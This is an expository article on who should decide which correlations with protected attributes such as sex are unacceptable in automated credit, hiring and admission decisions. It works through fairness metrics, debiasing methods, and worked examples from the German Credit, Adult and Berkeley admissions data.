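# Who should decide which correlations with protected attributes are unwanted in automated decisions: the case for domain experts and the evidence

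## How automated decisions come to depend on protected attributes

Banks, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use statistical models to help make decisions. A lender's model, for example, takes in facts about an applicant and returns a score, and the applicant gets the loan if the score falls on the right side of a cut-off. Law and policy restrict the part that some personal characteristics, such as sex, race, age and religion, may play in such decisions. These characteristics are usually called protected attributes, and the list differs between countries and kinds of decision. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) note in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that researchers often take their list from two American statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act.

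A modern scoring model learns its rules from past cases. Developers give a learning program many such cases, each with inputs (age, savings, years in the job) and a label that records the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or the employer hired the candidate. The program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, using anything in the inputs that helps. If past managers favoured men, sex helps predict who got the job, and the model comes to rely on it as readily as on exam grades. Dependence is the neutral word for any statistical link between a model's output and a protected attribute, whatever the cause.

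### Why deleting the column does not help much

Researchers have long known that deleting the protected column before training, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not stop decisions from depending on the protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", meaning that the other columns together still contain much of the information in the deleted one. An input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy. A first name, for example, is a strong proxy for sex. Waller and colleagues give the example of an insurer that leaves race out of its pricing but includes the customer's address and smoking status, both of which may correlate strongly with race.

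Deleting protected attributes from a dataset can leave enough information to infer them. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, using the Adult data, an extract from a 1994 US population survey on which researchers practise predicting who earns more than $50,000. They removed the columns for gender and marital status and trained a model to guess each person's gender from the rest. Its AUC was about 0.94. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random and 1 is perfect.) They then also removed age, race and every column with a correlation above 0.35 to any protected attribute, which left six columns on matters such as education, occupation and hours worked. The AUC fell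 only to about 0.80, while the most accurate income model went from 87.0% to 83.8% correct.

A model that could recover gender might still not use it. To test this, Cornacchia and colleagues took people for whom the income model had predicted low earnings and changed details other than gender, as little as possible, until the prediction became high. They then ran the altered profiles through the model that predicts gender. Women's altered profiles were classified as the opposite sex far more often than men's, by 67 to 79 percentage points across seven common types of model. The income models usually predicted a high income for a woman only after her details had been changed to resemble a man's. Cornacchia and colleagues call this bias. It certainly shows that the predictions depend on details associated with gender, but 31% of the men and only 11% of the women in these data earned over $50,000,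 so any model that tracks earnings will learn some association of this kind.

*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) points out that deleting the protected attribute's column also leaves a firm unable to measure the model's dependence on the attribute properly, or to correct it. Any model without the column passes the test of unawareness by definition, even if it relies on proxies for the attribute.

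### A gap in the German Credit data

The German Credit data are a standard example in this field. They hold 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975, with 20 inputs for each borrower and a label for whether the borrower kept to the contract (a good risk) or did not (a bad risk). Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, give the counts by sex:

| | Good risks | Bad risks | Total | Share good |
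|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 499 | 191 | 690 | 72.3% |
| Women | 201 | 109 | 310 | 64.8% |

Demographic parity is the requirement that each group receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. A lender whose model reproduced these records exactly would miss it by

499/690 − 201/310 = 0.723 − 0.648 = 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. A trained model's gap need not equal the gap in its data. Heidrich and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, and it rated women as bad risks 8.9 points more often than men.

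Whether a 7.5-point gap is large depends on the measure. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, which would pass the American four-fifths rule for hiring. Under that rule, a ratio below 80% sometimes serves as first evidence of discrimination (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020, *Bias and Discrimination in AI*). Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, which requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, the model give the favourable prediction at the same rate in every group. A lender with perfect foresight would approve every good risk among these loans and refuse every bad one. It would therefore satisfy equalized odds but still fail demographic parity by 7.5 points.

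The table works as an arithmetic example, but it should not be read as a finding about men and women, because the "women" in it include an unknown number of single men. The bank recorded sex jointly with marital status, and one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, according to the corrected edition of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). Sex therefore cannot be recovered from the file. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) found the data in 35 of the articles it surveyed, and many such articles split the borrowers by sex.

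### Where a gap can come from

Suppose, though, that the coding were sound. At least four things could lie behind the 7.5 points, and they call for different responses.

The groups may differ in their circumstances. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) finds that the "women" were younger, owned homes less often and had spent less time in their jobs than the other borrowers. In a hypothetical example, people in short employment repay 60% of the time and everyone else 80%, regardless of sex. If 38% of the men and 76% of the women were in short employment, the table would be the same.

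The labels may be systematically wrong for one group. Suppose men and women repaid at the same rate of 72.3%. About 224 of the 310 women would then be good risks. The records show only 201, which could happen if bank staff marked about 23 women as defaulters for minor lapses they forgave in men. Fabris and colleagues describe a real case of labels that don't measure what they are meant to in the COMPAS data, which concern an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The label records a new arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

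Label errors of this kind do a good deal of damage when the data contain proxies for the protected attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable, trained models on the result, and tested them on unaltered data. In the Adult data, before any labels were flipped, the model recognised true high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. The gap rose to 21 points when a fifth of the women's favourable labels were flipped, and to 55 when all of them were. The gap grew steeply where the other inputs identified the group almost perfectly, as in Adult and a set of chest X-rays. In COMPAS, where they identified race poorly (an AUC of 0.69), even flipping every label produced no significant change. This is because a model can learn the bias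 against a group only if its inputs distinguish that group, and otherwise the error spreads over everybody.

Uneven sampling is another possible cause. The term usually means that a group is too scarce in the training data for the model to learn about it. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether, the gap did not widen significantly in six of eight tests. Samples can also be uneven in other ways. The German file contains nobody whom the bank turned down. If the bank's officers had screened men more strictly than women, the men in the file would look like better payers than men in general. The file also contains a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank's books did. If bad loans were overrepresented tenfold (the true factor may be quite different), restoring the proper proportions would raise the shares of good risks to 96.3%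 and 94.9%, and the gap would shrink to 1.5 points.

Last, an input may stand in for something that nobody measured. The variable list in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes the instalment as a percentage of disposable income, but not income itself. If low income causes default and women earned less, a model will use sex, or a proxy for it, in place of income. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) observes that the qualities of a strong applicant, such as reliability, are impossible to measure directly, so every input is a stand-in to some degree. It also cites a narrow definition of "proxy discrimination" by Prince and Schwarcz that fits this case, in which an input predicts the outcome because it correlates with the protected attribute. Collecting income data would be a better remedy here than deleting columns.

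All these explanations fit the same four counts, so neither more loans of the same sort nor a better fairness metric would separate them. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that situations with different causal structures, which people might judge quite differently, can have exactly the same statistics of outcome, prediction and group. No test based only on those three quantities can tell such situations apart. They write that going further requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular inputs, which they preferred to avoid, but determining whether the gap is discrimination requires one or the other.

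### The reasons behind one loan decision

Interpreting inputs begins with finding out which ones the model used. Feature attribution is a family of methods that give each input a number for its contribution to one output. One of the best known, SHAP, starts from a base value, roughly the model's score for a borrower about whom it has no information, and divides the distance from there to the actual score among the inputs:

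score = base value + sum of the contributions.

SHAP measures an input's contribution by how much the score changes when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The order matters because inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose the borrower's sex raises the score by 0.06 when it is added first, but by only 0.02 when it is added after the state of her bank account. In a model with just those two inputs, the contribution of sex would be the average, 0.04.

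Heidrich and colleagues show such an explanation for a borrower in the German data. Their model scores the risk of a bad loan, and a score of 0.5 or more means "bad". The base value is about 0.27 and this borrower's score is 0.5, so the contributions add up to about 0.23. Three inputs raise her score the most: a current account in the band below 200 marks, less than four years in her present job, and being female. The amount she asked for, 2,278 marks, lowers it slightly. Because her score is exactly at the threshold, removing any one of the three largest contributions would, by this accounting, have changed the decision.

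If the developers had deleted the sex column, the explanation would have no entry for sex. Some of the influence of sex might then be included in the entries for employment or housing, where a reader could suspect it but not see it directly.

### Two questions, and two occasions for asking them

A loan officer who sees "being female" in that explanation can ask a factual question and a normative one. The factual question is whether, and why, the input bears on the outcome. For example, the officer might ask whether women with the same job and savings default more often, and if so, whether the reason is income or the way the bank kept its records. The normative question is whether the input may count in the decision even if it does predict the outcome. Repayment data help answer only the factual question, because even if a bank established beyond doubt that women default more often, the law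 could still forbid it to act on that fact. Ferrer and colleagues make a similar point about a model that prefers young applicants. Whether it discriminates depends on whether the job justifies the preference, which can't be determined from the ratio of young to old among those hired.

Choosing what information to use in an automated decision often raises two questions at once, whether the information is relevant and whether its correlation with a protected attribute is unwanted. Smoking, for example, clearly affects the cost of insuring someone's health, and it may also correlate with race. An actuary can estimate the effect on cost, but it is much less clear that an actuary should decide whether the correlation with race is a reason to leave smoking out of the price.

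The timing of human review also matters. In review before use, someone inspects the model's general reasoning, and an objection leads to a change in the model. In case-by-case oversight, someone can accept or override each decision, but the model stays the same. Two invented cases from Heidrich and colleagues show the difference. In the first, the model refuses a loan to a computer scientist because his contract is temporary. The expert knows that he will easily find other work and overrides the refusal, so case-by-case oversight works as intended. In the second, the model refuses a loan to a biology student because she is a woman. The expert agrees with the refusal, since she has no job and too little capital, but rejects the reason. An officer who could only accept or override decisions would accept this one, and the model would count sex against the next woman too. To prevent that, someone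 has to correct the model's reasoning.

Hardly anyone disputes that models pick up dependences on protected attributes, or that some of these are discrimination, but people disagree about who should decide which ones are. One view is that developers should remove every dependence, whatever its cause. Another is that a dependence is acceptable if it runs through a proper ground for the decision, called an "explanatory attribute". A third, which Heidrich and colleagues build into their method, is that domain experts, people trained in the field of the decision such as loan officers or physicians, should inspect the model's reasoning and pick out the unwanted correlations. The fourth is that expertise in lending or medicine confers no authority over what is fair, so the judgement should be left to the law and the people whom the decisions affect.

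## The view that every dependence should be removed

Some people want automated decisions to have no statistical link to sex, race or any other protected attribute, whatever produces the link. For a yes-or-no decision this amounts to demographic parity, so a lender could not defend a gap in approval rates between men and women by pointing to savings or time in the job. Few writers defend the demand in this strict form, but it shaped much of the early technical work. For example, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out to learn the most accurate models whose predictions do not correlate with the protected attribute.

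### The case against exceptions

The argument starts with bias in the labels. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau that wants to match candidates to jobs automatically. Its records count a match as successful if the company hired the candidate, but the companies systematically favoured white men for board posts. The better a model fits those records, the better it reproduces that preference. High accuracy doesn't justify the model, because it measures how well the model predicts whom employers chose, not who would have done the job well.

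*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, discusses how England assigned A-level grades in 2020. The pandemic had stopped the exams, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm fitted each school's grades to its past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak records got lower marks than they deserved. Poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities lost the most. After a public outcry, teachers' predictions replaced the algorithm's marks. That fixed the problem with the algorithm but, as Wachter and colleagues point out, did nothing about the inequality that had held down some schools' results for years.

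The case is harder to make when the labels are right. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage if he lost his job. If family support varies with ethnicity, then ethnicity predicts default, and using it makes the bank's model more accurate. They still consider this unacceptable. They also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers may not charge women less than men, even though male drivers have more accidents. But that ruling concerns the use of sex itself, and forbidding insurers to price on anything that differs between the sexes would go further.

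Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss what might justify requiring statistical parity. People are born with some potential, their circumstances turn it into actual abilities, and tests and records then measure those abilities, well or badly. A natural rule would require parity exactly when a gap between groups comes from unjust circumstances or faulty measurement. Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to this rule. Anyone who wants parity everywhere therefore needs a stronger premise. They could hold that gaps are practically always unjust, but it is easier to defend the premise that nobody can be trusted to say when they aren't.

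People who can grant exceptions may do so in their own interest. Wachter and colleagues accept some exceptions but warn that developers may deliberately pick favourable variables to excuse a gap. A lender with 20 inputs has many to choose from. If short employment accounted for the whole gap between men and women, as in the hypothetical example, a single exception would excuse all of it. Wachter and colleagues want firms to publish their choices along with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can dispute them. An opponent of exceptions could answer that disputes are slow and that the lender will usually know its data better than its critics do.

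Outsiders can also check parity fairly easily, since they need only the decisions and each applicant's group. To check equalized odds in a working system, they would also need to know which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues note that often the only way to find out would be to grant loans at random. Checking parity does require recording the protected attribute. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, argue for collecting it, with restricted access, so that regulators can audit the results. They observe that in a country where only men do military service, the age at which someone entered university is a clue to their sex. Nobody could list every such clue in advance, but a check on outcomes picks up their combined effect.

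The check is much less reliable for small groups. In the German Credit data, the 7.5-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 6 percentage points from sampling error alone. With a tenth as many women, the margin would be about 17 points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that standard metrics often flag violations in small groups that are essentially noise, and he replaces fixed thresholds with statistical tests that account for group size.

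### Metrics that preserve the existing distribution and metrics that transform it

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness metric bias preserving if a classifier that reproduces every label without error is certain to satisfy it. They use this name because a bias in the labels can never cause such a classifier to violate the metric. They call every other metric bias transforming. Equalized odds is bias preserving and demographic parity is bias transforming, as the example of the lender with perfect foresight illustrates. They count 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, two of them only if perfect prediction is possible without explicit use of the protected attribute.

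They recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people wherever the law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions, not merely applying the same rule to everyone. They argue that EU law has this aim. Part of their reasoning is procedural. Suppose a claimant shows that hiring in a field was unequal in the past, and the employer uses a model that preserves that pattern. The claimant then has an initial case of discrimination with little further evidence, and the employer must justify the practice.

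This supports only part of the case for removing every dependence. The bias-transforming group also includes *conditional* demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as a similar salary. A person can therefore reject the labels as the standard and still accept some gaps, as Wachter and colleagues do. They add that blindly enforcing parity in lending could leave people with loans they cannot repay.

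### Reweighing the German loans

Developers can remove a dependence from the training data, during training, or from the finished model's outputs. Reweighing, a method that Kamiran and Calders describe, works on the training data, and Heidrich and colleagues use it as a yardstick for their own expert-led method. It changes no record. Instead, it gives some records more influence than others during training, using the weight

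weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The top of the fraction is the share of the data that a combination, such as women with good labels, would have if sex and label were unrelated. The bottom is the share it actually has. Women make up 31% of the German borrowers, 70% of all the loans are good, and women with good loans are 20.1% of the total, so their weight is 0.310 × 0.700 / 0.201 = 1.08. The other weights follow in the same way:

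| | Loans | Weight | Weighted loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, good | 201 | 1.08 | 217 |
| Women, bad | 109 | 0.85 | 93 |
| Men, good | 499 | 0.97 | 483 |
| Men, bad | 191 | 1.08 | 207 |

After weighting, 217 of 310 women and 483 of 690 men have good labels, which is 70% in both groups. The group sizes and the total number of good loans stay the same.

The guarantee covers the weighted data, not the model trained on it. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on balanced data is likely to discriminate less. The hypothetical example in which repayment depends only on length of employment supports their caution. A model given only that input would predict repayment rates of 60% for people in short employment and 80% for everyone else if it were trained on the original data, and about 61% and 79% if it were trained on the reweighed data. The gap between men's and women's average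 scores would shrink only from 7.6 points to 6.8, because the model still relies on an input that differs between the groups.

In practice, methods of this family can do much better than that. Kamiran and Calders trained models on the Adult data and tested them on unaltered records. A decision tree predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. With preferential sampling, which duplicates or drops borderline records instead of weighting them, the gap fell to 3.3 points and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing kept accuracy high but did less well than preferential sampling on accuracy and discrimination taken together.

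Kamiran and Calders also calculate how much accuracy a perfect predictor loses if it must approve men and women at equal rates. If the German lender had to keep its total at 700 approvals, it would refuse 16 men who repaid and approve 16 women who defaulted, a loss of 3.2 points. If it could approve more people, it would need to add only about 23 women, a loss of 2.3 points. Those 23 approvals are bad loans if the labels are right, but correct decisions if bank staff wrongly marked the women as defaulters, as in one of the explanations considered earlier. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels.

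Critics often object that parity ignores merit and wastes resources. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) responds to the objection about waste by citing a review by the economists Holzer and Neumark, who judged the empirical case that affirmative action is inefficient to be "weak at best". But that evidence comes from affirmative action programmes, so a lender can't assume that it applies to credit scoring.

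### Adversarial training and erasure

*Fairway* (Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) lists adversarial debiasing among the methods that act during training. This method uses two models. One predicts the outcome, such as repayment, and the other, the adversary, predicts the borrower's sex from the first model's predictions. Training rewards the first model for accuracy and penalises it when the adversary predicts sex well, so the first model gradually stops using patterns that reveal sex.

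If no possible adversary could beat chance, the predictions would be independent of sex and parity would hold. But developers train against one particular adversary, which may fail because it is too simple or its training stopped too early. Ferrara proves in his thesis that when two things are independent, every classifier that guesses one from the other has an AUC of exactly 0.5. An adversary's AUC clearly above 0.5 therefore proves that some dependence remains, but an AUC of 0.5 does not prove that it has gone. A careful developer would train new, stronger adversaries on fresh data once the model is finished.

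Attribute erasure aims to remove information about a protected attribute from a neural network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from its inputs before it produces an output. If a representation held no information about sex, nothing the network computed from it alone could depend on sex. That would be a far stronger guarantee than parity in one kind of decision, because it would cover every decision based on that representation alone.

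Linear erasure, a common form of the method, guarantees much less. It alters the representation so that both groups have the same average on every number. A linear model fitted by least squares or logistic regression to predict sex can then do no better than give everyone the same probability. But suppose one of the numbers is now 0 for every man and −1 or +1, equally often, for women. Its average is 0 for both sexes, so it doesn't help the linear model. A rule that checks whether the number differs from 0 would still identify every woman, and the later layers of a network can learn such a rule. Linear erasure doesn't ensure parity either, because a lender that approved everyone whose number exceeded 0.5 would accept half the women and none of the men.

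The surest way for a lender to equalise approval rates between men and women is to rank them separately and set a different cut-off for each group. Approval rates then match, apart from rounding and ties, among the applicants used to set the cut-offs. But the lender uses sex in every decision, so this is also the most awkward method for anyone who wants sex to play no part. Kamiran and Calders avoid it partly for that reason and partly because it can lead to what they call "reverse discrimination", for which a firm may be legally liable.

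### Choosing carelessly within a group

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that parity "enables laziness", since an organisation can meet it while selecting carefully in one group and at random in the other. Suppose the German lender approves 70% of each sex. It picks the men so well that all 483 repay, but it chooses the 217 women by lot. About 141 of those women would repay and 76 would default. The approval rates are identical, but the next set of records would show a repayment rate of 100% for men and only 65% for women.

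*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes two ways an organisation can meet parity and still pick the wrong people from a group. In the first, it deliberately picks unqualified members so that it can later cite their failure as a reason to exclude the group. In the second, it looks for talent by selecting people who studied economics, unaware that the most talented people in one community tend to choose other subjects.

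Defenders can reply that they never proposed parity on its own. Kamiran and Calders also ask for accuracy, and a lender that draws women by lot loses money on 76 of them. That loss discourages laziness, but it won't stop someone who is willing to pay for a bad result or help an organisation that doesn't know it is choosing badly. A better safeguard is to compare repayment among the approved borrowers of each group, which would immediately expose the gap between 65% and 100%. This requires no random loans, because approved borrowers go on to repay or default. However, the check relies on the labels again, with whatever bias they contain.

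Parity between men and women also allows a lender to favour some women over others, for instance by approving mostly the young ones. Auditors can check smaller groups for this, but the margins of error soon become very wide.

### Equal outcomes for unequal reasons

Approval rates can also match because two differences cancel out. Ferrara gives an example of a model that adds two inputs. In one group the first input averages +2 and the second −2, and in the other group these averages are reversed. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds, although the first input helps one group and hurts the other.

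To detect this, his thesis defines equal treatment as a property of explanations, an idea that first appeared in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023). Shapley values, the averaging method behind SHAP, measure how much each input contributed to a person's score. The model gives equal treatment if these contributions, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute. Equal treatment implies demographic parity because the contributions and a constant add up to the score, but the example shows that a model can satisfy parity without giving equal treatment.

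The test uses a second model, the "inspector". Developers train the decision model on one part of the data and compute explanations of its predictions for another part. They then train the inspector to predict each person's group from those explanations and measure its AUC on a third part. In simulations with 10,000 cases, the inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5 when the decision model did not use an input that correlated with the group. When the model used that input, the AUC rose with the strength of the correlation. On recent US census data, the inspector detected differences between some pairs of racial groups that a test on the predictions alone missed. Education contributed heavily to this result, and the number of hours worked contributed much less.

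The finding on education shows that "equal treatment" is too strong a name for what the test measures. In a simple linear model with independent inputs, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by how far the person's value is from the average. A model could therefore give each year of education the same weight for everybody and still fail the test, because one group has had fewer years of it. The inspector detects that the groups' explanations differ, but it cannot distinguish a difference in how the model treats them from a difference in their circumstances. This doesn't matter to someone who wants every dependence removed, since they would remove both. They would, however, have to remove more than parity requires.

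### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Developers who want to remove a dependence have many methods and little basis for ranking them. Waller and colleagues analysed 33 methods in 2023 and concluded that the published results are not directly comparable, because researchers had used different metrics, models and data. Researchers had tested 32 of them on the Adult data, which date from 1994, and 15 on the German loans.

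More recent work focuses heavily on where a gap comes from. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses Shapley values to test whether a model meets a group fairness criterion and to trace any gap to particular inputs. Ferrara's thesis includes the equal treatment test, which is stricter than parity, but it also criticises parity for treating a correlation as unfair when it runs through a legitimate input such as education. For rankings of job or loan applicants, he therefore proposes a different test, which checks whether any link to the protected attribute remains among people with the same relevant qualifications. The auditor must first decide which qualifications are relevant.

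## The view that some dependence is justified

Waller and colleagues' definition of unwanted bias includes system outputs that "directly correlate with protected personal characteristics". Taken literally, that covers some differences that few people would call discrimination. In the Adult data, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. If a model had to equalize the average salaries of men and women, men would get about 14% less per hour than women. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, call this reverse discrimination. They argue that developers should remove only the part of a gap that acceptable attributes don't explain.

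Hours worked can't explain the whole income gap in these data, since men were nearly three times as likely as women to earn over $50,000. Anyone who thinks some dependence is justified therefore needs a way to measure how much of a gap an attribute explains and a way to decide which attributes are acceptable explanations.

### Splitting a gap in two

An explanatory attribute, as Žliobaitė and colleagues define it, correlates with the protected attribute and also gives objective information about the outcome. Suppose a lender treats full-time work as one, and its records look like this:

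| | Share of men | Share of women | Men approved | Women approved | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 70% | 40% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Part-time | 30% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The lender approves 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 71% of the men and 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 58% of the women, so the gap is 13 points. Part of it arises because more men work full-time. The rest arises because the lender approves full-time men more readily than full-time women. To separate the two, Žliobaitė and colleagues ask how large the gap would be if men and women with the same employment status had the same chance of approval. For that common chance they take the average of the men's rate and the women's rate. The explained difference is then a sum over the values of the explanatory attribute:

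explained difference = Σ (share of men − share of women) × average approval rate

= (0.70 − 0.40) × 0.75 + (0.30 − 0.60) × 0.50 = 0.225 − 0.150 = 0.075.

So full-time work explains 7.5 of the 13 points, and 5.5 points remain unexplained.

The average is an assumption about what an unbiased lender would have done. Žliobaitė and colleagues justify it with a simple model of prejudice, in which the decision-maker scores everyone on merit, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women. Such a bias changes only the decisions near the cut-off, and roughly as many men gain from it as women lose. The same records also fit two other assumptions. If the lender judged men correctly and only marked women down, the proper rate for full-time workers would be 80%, and the split would be 9 points explained and 4 unexplained. If the lender judged women correctly and favoured men,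 the split would be 6 and 7.

Pooling men and women to get the common rate can make bias against women look like selectivity in the programs they tend to choose. Žliobaitė and colleagues show this with an imaginary university where 80% of the women and 20% of the men apply to medicine, and everyone else applies to computer science. Medicine admits 15% of its female and 25% of its male applicants, and computer science admits 35% and 45%. Averaging the male and female rates within each program explains 12 of the 22 percentage points between men's and women's overall admission rates. Pooling would raise that to almost 16. Most of medicine's applicants are women, whom the university discriminates against, so medicine appears more selective than it is and the formula counts too much of the gap as explained.

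The overall gap can even have the wrong sign. If all the women applied to computer science and all the men to medicine, this university would admit 35% of the women and 25% of the men. It would appear to favour women under a parity check, even though it still marked them down by 10 points in both subjects.

Žliobaitė and colleagues adapt two older methods so that they remove only the unexplained part. One, local massaging, handles full-time and part-time applicants separately. Within each category, it relabels some men just above the cut-off as refusals and some women just below it as approvals, until both sexes reach the average rate. The older methods equalise overall rates. When the researchers applied them to the Adult data and treated marital status as explanatory, the result favoured women over men of the same marital status.

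An attribute can explain a gap arithmetically without justifying it. In the Adult data, the family relationship column explains a great deal, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", which reveal the person's sex. The formula still treats this column the same way it treats hours worked.

### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known real case of an explained difference comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 the university admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that it had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if admission were unrelated to sex. They then looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four had a statistically significant shortfall of women, totalling 26 places, and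 six had a significant shortfall of men, totalling 64.

Women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, which explains the missing places. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English, for example, but 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated the number of women expected to be admitted to each department, and the total was 1,433. The university admitted 1,493, which was 60 more than expected.

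The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for six departments:

| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

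Across the six departments, the men's admission rate is 14.2 points higher than the women's. Choice of department explains 17.7 points by the formula of Žliobaitė and colleagues, which leaves a difference of 3.5 points in women's favour. Almost all of that remainder comes from department A, where only 108 women applied.

These calculations assume that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues state this assumption openly, and they make it because testing it would have been very difficult. If the women who applied to department A were much stronger than the men, an admission rate of 82% might not show that the department favoured women.

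### Resolving variables and proxies

Applicants choose a department before the admission decision, and their choice influences it, which is partly why the choice seems a reasonable explanation. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, make such reasoning explicit with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. At Berkeley, arrows run from gender to department and from department to admission, and another might run directly from gender to admission. They call department a resolving variable, meaning that gender influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if any chain of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

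If nobody names a resolving variable, the rule forbids every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision, much as demographic parity forbids every statistical link between the two. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the rule resembles equalized odds.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. Under what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy, their term for an input that someone has judged ought not to affect the decision. The two viewpoints differ most over inputs that nobody has thought about. A sceptical bank could not use such an input if sex influenced it, but a benevolent bank could use it until somebody objected.

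Deleting a proxy does not always cancel its influence. Suppose a lender marks neighbourhood as a proxy, and each extra point on some scale of neighbourhood wealth raises a resident's savings by half a point. A model scores applicants as

score = a × neighbourhood + b × savings.

Moving someone to a neighbourhood one point higher would change the score by a + 0.5b. Deleting neighbourhood from the model makes a zero but leaves the effect through savings, 0.5b. To cancel that effect, the developers have to keep neighbourhood in the model and set a = −0.5b. Differences in savings from other sources still affect the score, which is acceptable under the benevolent viewpoint. The developers also need to know that the effect of neighbourhood on savings is half a point, and a correlation between the two wouldn't establish that, because richer people may choose richer neighbourhoods.

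*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, describes marking variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls". The graph records which influences people accept but contains no reason for accepting them.

### Path-specific effects and business necessity

Sometimes an input is acceptable by one route but not by another, so the judgement has to concern whole paths. A path-specific effect is the change in a decision that would result if the protected attribute changed along chosen paths only. In the lending example, if no hidden factor distorts the relations between sex, hours and approval, applying the lender's rules for men to the women without changing their hours would raise their approval rate from 58% to 62%. The direct path then accounts for 4 points. Giving them the men's hours as well would raise the rate to 71%, so the path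 through employment accounts for 9 points. Changing the hours first would give 6 points for employment and 7 for the direct path. The results differ because being a man helps only full-time applicants. The explained difference of 7.5 points is halfway between 6 and 9.

American employment law allows some practices that disadvantage a group if they are relevant to the business, an exception called business necessity. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives data scientists a way to divide a disparity among causal pathways and set aside those that business necessity covers. Someone lists the pathways they accept in a business necessity set. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes direct, indirect and spurious pathways, and allows three verdicts on each. Spurious pathways arise from causes that the protected attribute shares with the outcome.

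A pathway outside the set counts as discriminatory, while one with strong necessity does not. Weak necessity lies between them and addresses the harm that a cut-off can add. Suppose a model estimates that every man in some category has an 81% chance of repaying and every woman 79%, and the lender approves anyone at 80% or above. A 2-point difference in the estimates becomes a 100-point difference in approval rates. Weak necessity allows the 2-point difference but not the 98 points that the cut-off adds. This distinction is useful to a lender who thinks an input is relevant but doesn't want a small difference in estimates to decide who gets a loan.

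The set also connects two metrics that are generally incompatible, demographic parity and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction turn out equally well whichever group they belong to. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) shows that the two metrics are the ends of a spectrum of fairness notions, and that the choice of what counts as business necessity determines the position between them. Accepting nothing as a necessity leads towards demographic parity, and accepting everything leads towards predictive parity. On this account, people who argue about metrics are often arguing about what belongs in the set.

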